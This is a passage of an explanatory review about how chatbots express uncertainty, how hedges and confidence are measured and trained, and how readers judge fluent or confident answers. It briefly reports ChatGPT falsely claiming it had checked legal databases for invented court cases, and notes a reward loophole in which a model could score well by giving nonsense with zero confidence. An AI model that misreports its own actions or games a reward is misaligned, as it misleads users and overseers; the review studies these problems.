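Yona and colleagues used a language model to judge how decisive each hedge sounded, and checked its judgments against a survey that covered only 18 phrases. To get a broader set of human judgments, Tao and colleagues had four chatbots write 40,000 answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of them, and paid five online workers to rate how decisive each one sounded from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

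The 7-point figure understates how much readers differ, because Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for the intended level of confidence. That left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and they tested their model on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. They acknowledge that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence.

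Tao and colleagues used this scale to measure whether models hedged more when their answers were wrong. Without special instructions, the models mostly didn't, but telling them to hedge when unsure helped some of them a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC on SimpleQA rose from 0.62 to 0.82, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5's AUC barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.53. A model can also raise its AUC by declining to answer, which the researchers count as zero confidence. GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 without being told to hedge, probably because it declines so many SimpleQA questions.

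These results are more encouraging than the 2024 ones, but Yona and colleagues compared hedges with the model's own consistency, while Tao and colleagues compared them with whether the answers were correct. The models were also newer, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is real progress.

Users rarely tell a chatbot to hedge, so Tao and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to do it unprompted. They had the model answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times, then assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much its answers agreed. Larger chatbots generated 40 sentences per question, worded to match its confidence level, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 examples.

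After training, the AUC of the model's unprompted hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The gain on SimpleQA was small. The AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, still below the 0.66 the untrained model reached when told to hedge, and the calibration error stayed at about 0.76. The training questions came from SimpleQA, so unfamiliar questions can't explain the small gain. A model this small gets most of SimpleQA wrong, and training on 200 questions didn't teach it to sound as doubtful as it should.

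Yeh and colleagues leave the model alone and rewrite its answers afterwards. Their system starts from any of several confidence signals, such as agreement among samples, and corrects it using questions with known answers. If μ is the original confidence, the corrected value is

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The system learns *w* and *b* from the known answers. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.8, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.60 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.14. The system then looks up hedges that roughly match the corrected confidence, and a language model works them into the answer.

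When the confidence figures came from agreement among samples, the rewriting cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three tests. It also did better than telling the model to hedge, or giving the rewriting model the corrected figure without a list of suitable phrases. But the correction can't improve discrimination as long as *w* is positive, because it moves the confidence figures up or down without changing how the answers rank.

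Yeh and colleagues used three small language models as stand-ins for human readers. They checked the models against human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but did not show the rewritten answers to users. Steyvers and colleagues did use human participants to test wording matched to a model's confidence.

### Are hedges measurements or habits?

People hedge for many reasons besides doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge more when they address someone of higher status, want to be polite, or might take the blame for a mistake. Listeners allow for this, taking "possible" to mean a higher chance when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Across studies, people have used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

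A model trained on human writing can pick up the habit of hedging to suit a social role. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well their stated confidence matched their accuracy also varied widely between roles. Since the questions were the same, much of the hedging must have come from the role rather than from doubt about the answer.

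Percentages have the same problem. In the text collections that Ulmer and colleagues examined, "100%" was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were certain, while "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Phrases and percentages common in the collections also tended to be common in the models' answers. This is weaker evidence than the role experiment, because the researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts, and common phrases will be common in almost any English text.

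Ulmer and colleagues argue for "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt. They reason that users will treat a chatbot as a conversation partner whatever its designers do, and that a figure such as 65% can suggest more precision than the model has. They want models to use the same phrase for similarly likely things, as individual people tend to do, to adapt to the listener, and to explain why they are unsure.

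One objection to chatbots that hedge like people is that they may also copy the hedges people use to be polite or protect themselves, and users will mistake these for information about how reliable the answer is. The researchers' own experiment supports this objection. It applies equally to percentages and to words like "probably" when a model produces them out of habit.

The objection is much weaker when a measurement decides which phrase appears, as in the retrained Qwen3-8B or the rewriting system. "Probably" is still vague, but it appears because the model's answers agreed to a certain extent. This approach suits consistent phrasing better than phrasing adapted to each listener, because a user who compares two answers needs "probably" to mean the same thing in both.

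### Training with a scoring rule

A more direct way to tie stated confidence to accuracy is to reward the model for getting it right. Ordinary training on questions with checkable answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it rewards guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted a penalty for the squared gap between *q* and the outcome:

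$$R = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[R] &= p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \\ &= 2pq - q^2 \\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2 \end{aligned}$$

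The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, had this loophole.

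Some penalties can make deliberate nonsense more rewarding than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score, another standard choice, grows without limit as a model becomes more certain of something false. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model honestly reports that confidence, its expected reward is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, this is about −0.23, while deliberate nonsense with a confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would do better by not trying. The squared penalty can never exceed 1, so an honest attempt always earns at least as much as nonsense.

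Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
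|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, and its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One would expect these results from a model that states nearly 100% confidence in everything, like an extreme version of user A. The scoring rule removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a separate run on maths problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the scoring rule and 0.26 without it, at almost the same accuracy.

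Asking for more reflection helped much less than training with the scoring rule. When Damani and colleagues told the right-or-wrong model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring rule had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The comparison slightly favours the scoring rule, since the other model had never been trained to state its confidence. A tougher comparison is with a second model trained specifically to judge the first one's answers. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, so the scoring rule's advantage in calibration was small. The model trained with the scoring rule was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar questions (0.68 against 0.58). However, its calibration error on those questions was still large,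 at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The method also depends on questions whose answers a computer can check, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots. It penalizes a chatbot equally for being 30 points overconfident or 30 points underconfident, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous when the stakes are high.

### What developers say they want

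OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents address uncertainty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. As a guideline, it ranked below instructions from developers and users. On 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how its models should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises.

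Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to help train its models. According to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the document lists being "calibrated" as part of honesty. *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, also rejects help given in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". The two aims are compatible, because a calibrated model would hedge only when it had reason to. If a model hedged every answer or none, users couldn't use its hedging to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

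Neither company claims that its models already meet these standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it, and Askell and Carlsmith say something similar about Claude. Guo and Wolfe presented tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), where they call the Spec a "north star".

Developers also respond to what users like. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. Removing a caveat improves calibration only if the answer was probably right.

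## What do people go by when they judge a fluent answer?

Users can't see a chatbot's model confidence, and its hedges are a poor guide, so they have to judge its answers by other signs. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, asks which of those signs are reliable. Magnus believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, knowing that it might be mistaken, and wonders whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust.

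### Judging a chatbot like any other source

Magnus takes five strategies that people commonly use on claims they find online and tries each one on a chatbot.

| Strategy | Why it helps with other sources | Magnus' verdict on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: is this an established source? | Established sources have a reputation for getting things right | Fails |
| Style: does it read like an expert's writing? | People usually learn a field's language along with its facts | Fails |
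| Content: could this be true? | Even a layperson can recognise a wild claim | Works only for rejecting answers |
| Spot checks: is it right about what I already know? | A source's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does | Easily misleads |
| Sampling: do several sources agree? | Independent sources seldom make the same mistake | Little help if the sources are all chatbots |

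Magnus argues that chatbots should not be treated as authorities because they model what people write and have no separate model of the world. Their output is therefore "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. An obvious counterexample comes from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such records with histories of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, and that any of this text can lead it to wrong answers.

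Indifference to truth can't be decisive, though, because the shop's website is indifferent too. How often a source is right about the kind of thing in question matters more, and AI now has an impressive record on some very hard questions. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a Radboud University page about its research, says OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Magnus argues more convincingly that a good record in one area may not carry over to another. A chatbot's reliability changes with the model, the latest update, the topic and the wording of the question.

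When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it links to can give its answer some authority, but only if the user opens them. Otherwise a citation is just another sign of expertise that a model can imitate. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

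Of the cues people use to judge an answer, style is the one chatbots undermine most. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent years around physics and learned some of it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between being able to talk as experts do and being able to contribute to their work, and in people the two abilities tend to go together. A language model learns to write like a physicist directly from physicists' writing, so its style is no sign that it has the physics right.

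Implausible content is still a good reason to reject an answer. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. One answer traced the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see from its name that two of the three are wrong, and so has reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

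Accepting an answer because it is plausible is riskier. Among people, a plausible claim may be good enough when the stakes are low, because speakers usually signal when they are guessing. Magnus's view that a chatbot can't distinguish a guess from an assertion fairly describes the unhedged prose that most users get. But it is too strong in general, since Tao and colleagues found that some models' hedges helped separate right answers from wrong ones when the instructions asked for hedging.

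Magnus uses "calibration" to mean spot checks, not a match between confidence and accuracy. ChatGPT's answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, could be quite good. When Magnus asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis first, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. But when Magnus asked about inductive risk first and then how the thesis related to it, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs, often terrible ones. So the questions a careful reader might use as a test made the next answer worse.

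Work by Kalai and colleagues on rare facts implies another weakness in spot checks. The facts a reader already knows tend to be widely written about, so a model is most likely to have learned them. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of well-known facts in a field and 40% of obscure ones. A reader who tests it on ten well-known facts will probably see nine or ten right answers, but will learn almost nothing about whether it is right about the obscure fact they wanted to ask about.

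Magnus is too pessimistic about sampling. Asking several chatbots would have exposed the false dissertation titles, and agreement among repeated answers was one of the better signals that Tao and colleagues tested. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though this may partly reflect differences between people who check and people who don't. Different models can also share a misconception.

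Magnus' other objection is that sampling takes time and attention, so people who have a chatbot's answer will often look no further. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, although all of them had access to fact-checking tools.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists were studying how people respond to confident speakers long before chatbots. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and might give a stock a 70% chance of rising, while the other was overconfident and might give the same stock 90%.

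*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001), an early report on Price and Stone's work, describes two advisers who judged 24 stocks and were right about equally often. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, compared with about half if confidence had made no difference. The students also tended to think that the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

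People's confidence does indicate their accuracy to some extent. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study that measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy separately for each participant and found an average of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They doubt that the result applies to eyewitnesses, who may feel that they ought to know what happened because they were there. Wixted and Wells (2017) are more positive about eyewitnesses, and conclude that when the police test them properly, a highly confident first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate.

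When a listener knows nothing else about two people, it makes sense to believe the more confident one. This depends on speakers sounding less sure when they know less. Preference training weakens that connection in chatbots, because it can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it than when they had been unsure. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and either got the time of a theft right or was wrong by an hour and a half.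 Students found the confident witness more credible when they saw no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible when they saw one.

In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the unsure one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from later experiments that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy only until they see how closely the two are related. These researchers use good "calibration" to mean being confident when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to discrimination.

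In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the witness and stock experiments had different results because the witnesses' mistakes were so easy to see. To test this, they varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. In the larger of their two experiments, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs and earned tickets in a $100 lottery for accurate guesses.

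After each guess, an adviser suggested a ten-pound range and gave a confidence, which averaged about 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unsure ones. Some advisers were right every time, and others were wrong every time, by 20 pounds or more. Participants could then revise their guess, and Sah and colleagues measured how far they moved towards the advice:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

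Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has a score of 0.75. The table gives the averages.

| Could participants learn how accurate the adviser had been? | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, free after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Yes, for one lottery ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| No | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers (0.82) much more than inaccurate ones (0.53), and the effect of confidence was small enough to be due to chance. They also rated the confident adviser who was always wrong as the least credible, which is consistent with the witness experiments. Without feedback, they followed accurate and inaccurate advisers almost equally (0.77 and 0.79), and confidence made a large difference.

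Most chatbot users are probably in the middle row, because they could check an answer but would have to spend time on it. In that group, 53% of the people with an unsure adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right had no effect on how often they paid. People who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 42% towards an unsure one's, while those who paid treated the two alike. The people who paid may already have been more careful, but the advisers' confidence was assigned at random, so it does seem to have discouraged checking. If chatbots have the same effect, a confident wrong answer misleads users and makes them less likely to discover the error.

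Participants trusted the adviser somewhat less when they couldn't check the advice. They rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it. Yet they followed the advice about equally in both cases (0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it). A user may likewise express doubts about chatbots in a survey but still follow their answers.

It is less clear whether thoughtful people resist confidence better. Price and Stone found some evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports nearly the opposite: people who think reflectively judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so the two results could both be right. The second paper also found that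 advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. That should reassure developers who worry that hedging makes a chatbot look incompetent, as long as the chatbot hedges only some answers.

The few results on chatbots are similar. In a 24-person study at Aalborg University, participants found confident answers more credible and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source of information. But some became sceptical when the chatbot sounded very sure and couldn't back up its answers, and one lost trust "immediately". The study is too small to show how common that reaction is.

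### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Readers are also influenced by how easily they take in a statement, which psychologists call processing fluency. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

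Ease of reading may work as a sign of truth because it often comes from familiarity. People take in a statement more easily if they have met it before, and they have probably met a true statement more often than any particular false one. Someone could wrongly place Osorno in dozens of countries, but few people are likely to have read any one of those mistakes repeatedly. This reasoning fails for chatbots, which can put a claim that nobody has ever made into a sentence that reads as easily as a well-known fact. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts the related "truth effect" among the reasons people may feel that language models are out to deceive them.

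Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated a fluent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one whose answers were correct. If the effects of fluency and errors simply add up, fluency raised the rating by as much as the false statements lowered it. Making a curt, faulty chatbot fluent would then improve its rating as much as removing all its false statements. Users may still have noticed some of the errors and marked the fluent chatbot down for them, but made up the difference because it wrote well.

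Processing fluency alone also can't explain the Radboud result. Reber and Schwarz changed only the colour of the print, but a curt answer differs from a fluent one in more than readability. It may also seem less expert, less helpful or less friendly, and any of these could lower its rating.

The way an answer is written seems to affect trust in practical subjects too. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained misinformation. People were still inclined to trust the answers because they were polite and well expressed. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), a conversational tone or greater length can raise trust even in wrong answers.

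### Does knowing the subject protect readers?

Magnus quotes Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who write that chatbots' errors are often "obvious to an expert but easy to miss for anyone else". An expert's knowledge, like the free feedback in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, shows that a confident source was wrong, and people then tend to rate that source lower. But the knowledge has to cover the particular claim, and the reader has to stop and use it. If a reader could recognise 80% of the false statements in some field but stops to consider only half of what they read, they will catch 40% of the errors. If an answer contains three errors, and the reader's chances of catching them are independent, they will miss all three about 22% of the time (0.6³). With the same knowledge, a reader who considers only a quarter of the statements will catch 20% of the errors and miss all three about 51%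 of the time.

People seem to pay less attention when the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several anonymised chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators scored qualities such as reasoning, coherence, usefulness and language, and whether the cited sources existed and were relevant. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible. Neat structure and plausible-looking citations helped hide the errors.

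The evaluators also often confused an answer's correctness with its relevance, its consistency and whether its sources supported it. Evidently, people don't always judge each quality separately, even when a form has a separate box for each. Someone who finds an answer clear and relevant may rate it highly for correctness without checking it.

Density may only partly explain the slip. Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed the tasks and the scoring method from round to round, moving from rating scales to checklists, and evaluators may also have got tired. Someone reading a long answer at the end of a working day would face both density and tiredness anyway. Both could also affect the people whose ratings developers use in preference training. If those raters rely on surface cues when answers are hard to check, the training will reward good presentation most on the questions where users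 are least able to spot a mistake.

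## How well do people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones?

People who read a chatbot's answer and explanation without looking anything up do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the answer is right. This was the main result of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each judged 40 answers from one of three models released between 2022 and 2024.

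GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the second, another 179 people read explanations written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The last two columns cover the cases where that wording matched the model's confidence.

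| Model | Model confidence: ECE | AUC | Readers, default explanations: ECE | AUC | Readers, matched wording: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

For a pair of GPT-3.5 answers, one right and one wrong, the model's confidence would be higher in the right one about 75% of the time, but a reader's confidence only 59% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also badly calibrated, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as the model but still no better at telling which answers were wrong.

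The way the researchers obtained the explanations may be part of the reason. They told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so it justified the answer whether its confidence was 40% or 95%. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this also happens in ordinary use, because a model that has given an answer then generates text that fits it. They also suggest that preference training contributes, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

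In the second experiment, people were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about nine words. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference small enough to be chance. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a poor answer as a good one.

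Readers who thought they knew a subject were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the two groups were equally badly calibrated. This is weak evidence about experts, because participants only rated their own knowledge and few were likely to be specialists.

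### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in answers that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident in answers that began "I am sure". Hedges could therefore help if they appeared on the answers that were likely to be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation, keeping only the judgements from the second experiment in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. In these judgements, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, although their AUC was still below each model's own.

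The table somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the cut-off settings they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both still better than with default explanations. The evidence for a better AUC was at least moderate in only about half of those settings. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar gains.

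No participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative, so none could learn that such hedges were worth heeding. The simulation may understate how much people could learn from such a chatbot over time, or overstate how much they would use it outside an experiment.

Getting better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones also didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves. Over both experiments, people who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, while the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants agreed with the model in 82% of cases, and when they disagreed, they usually knew too little to correct it.

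The task's format explains much of this. Suppose the model's output gives option C a 40% chance of being right. The other three options then average 20% each. A reader who knows nothing about the subject now knows that C is probably wrong, but C is still the best choice. The warning would be useful to someone who could decline to answer or look the question up, but the experiment allowed neither.

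People who bring their own knowledge can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. When teams started with the right answer, they abandoned it for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice. Teams also treated agreement as a sign of reliability, which sometimes misled them. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice in 64.5% of cases. People also trusted different features of an explanation from those that predicted whether the AI was right.

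### The same hedge in different languages

Hedges work only if readers understand them as intended, which depends partly on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They used ten worked examples, half confident and half unsure, to show the models how to add a phrase about their certainty. Speakers of each language then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty.

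GPT-4o's confidence phrases largely matched the habits of each language. In Japanese, where hedging is normal, 59% of them were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Answers with strong phrases were wrong least often in English, at 11%, and most often in Mandarin, at 18%. The comparison is rough because the researchers excluded responses without a confidence phrase, and GPT-4o often left it out. It included one in 89% of its French responses but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones.

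Rathi and colleagues tested how people read such phrases by recruiting bilingual people who spoke English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language. Everyone saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the response or look the answer up later. Because they never saw an answer, the experiment measured the effect of the wording but not whether they would have spotted a mistake.

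People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether it expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. French and German raters classed their equivalents of "I think it is X" as moderate, while Japanese raters classed theirs as weak. Yet weak phrases discouraged reliance less in Japanese, presumably because speakers use them so often that they don't reliably signal doubt. Because hedges translate poorly, a scale that turns English hedges into percentages, like the one Tao and colleagues built, would need new ratings for each language.

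Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves of their study by multiplying how often strongly worded answers were wrong by how often people relied on strong wording. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
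| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

They call the product "overreliance risk" and conclude that it is highest in Japanese. But this measure covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. Since 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, at most 41% were strong. Per 100 answers, people would therefore follow at most 4.8 strongly worded mistakes in Japanese and about 5.1 in German. The ranking could change again if the calculation included hedged wrong answers, which people were also more willing to follow in Japanese.

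### Do these results apply to newer models?

Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues seemed overconfident partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so many were difficult for the models. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that participants saw. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

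If readers' confidence in GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers averaged 75% on both sets of questions, they would be 12 points overconfident on the selected questions and 10 points underconfident on the larger sample. The overconfidence measured in such a study is therefore a poor guide to whether readers are overconfident in everyday use, or by how much. Discrimination is less sensitive to the share of right answers, although it can also change with the mix of easy and hard questions.

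For the same reason, a more accurate chatbot can make its users look better calibrated even if they do nothing differently. User A, who gives 90% confidence to every answer, would be perfectly calibrated with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, but still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

People adjust to a system's record, though perhaps not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A bidder who cared only about the average payoff and expected the same failure rate would have offered up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

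People may have bid low because they disliked the risk or the effort of writing a prompt, rather than because they expected failure. But those reasons don't readily explain why bids fell by only 6 cents when the payoff fell by 20. This small drop is an example of what Lee and See call poor resolution. Bids were also similar whether the tool had failed on easy diagrams or hard ones, averaging 23 and 25 cents.

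Models may not have become much better at telling their own right answers from wrong ones either. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that recent gains in factual accuracy came mostly from teaching models more facts rather than from making them better at recognising what they don't know. The AUCs they collected from earlier studies mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71, and found that cutting its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions would also lose 52% of its right answers. The loss would be about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or more. A reader with an AUC of 0.60 who tried to filter answers this strictly would do worse than the simulated model.

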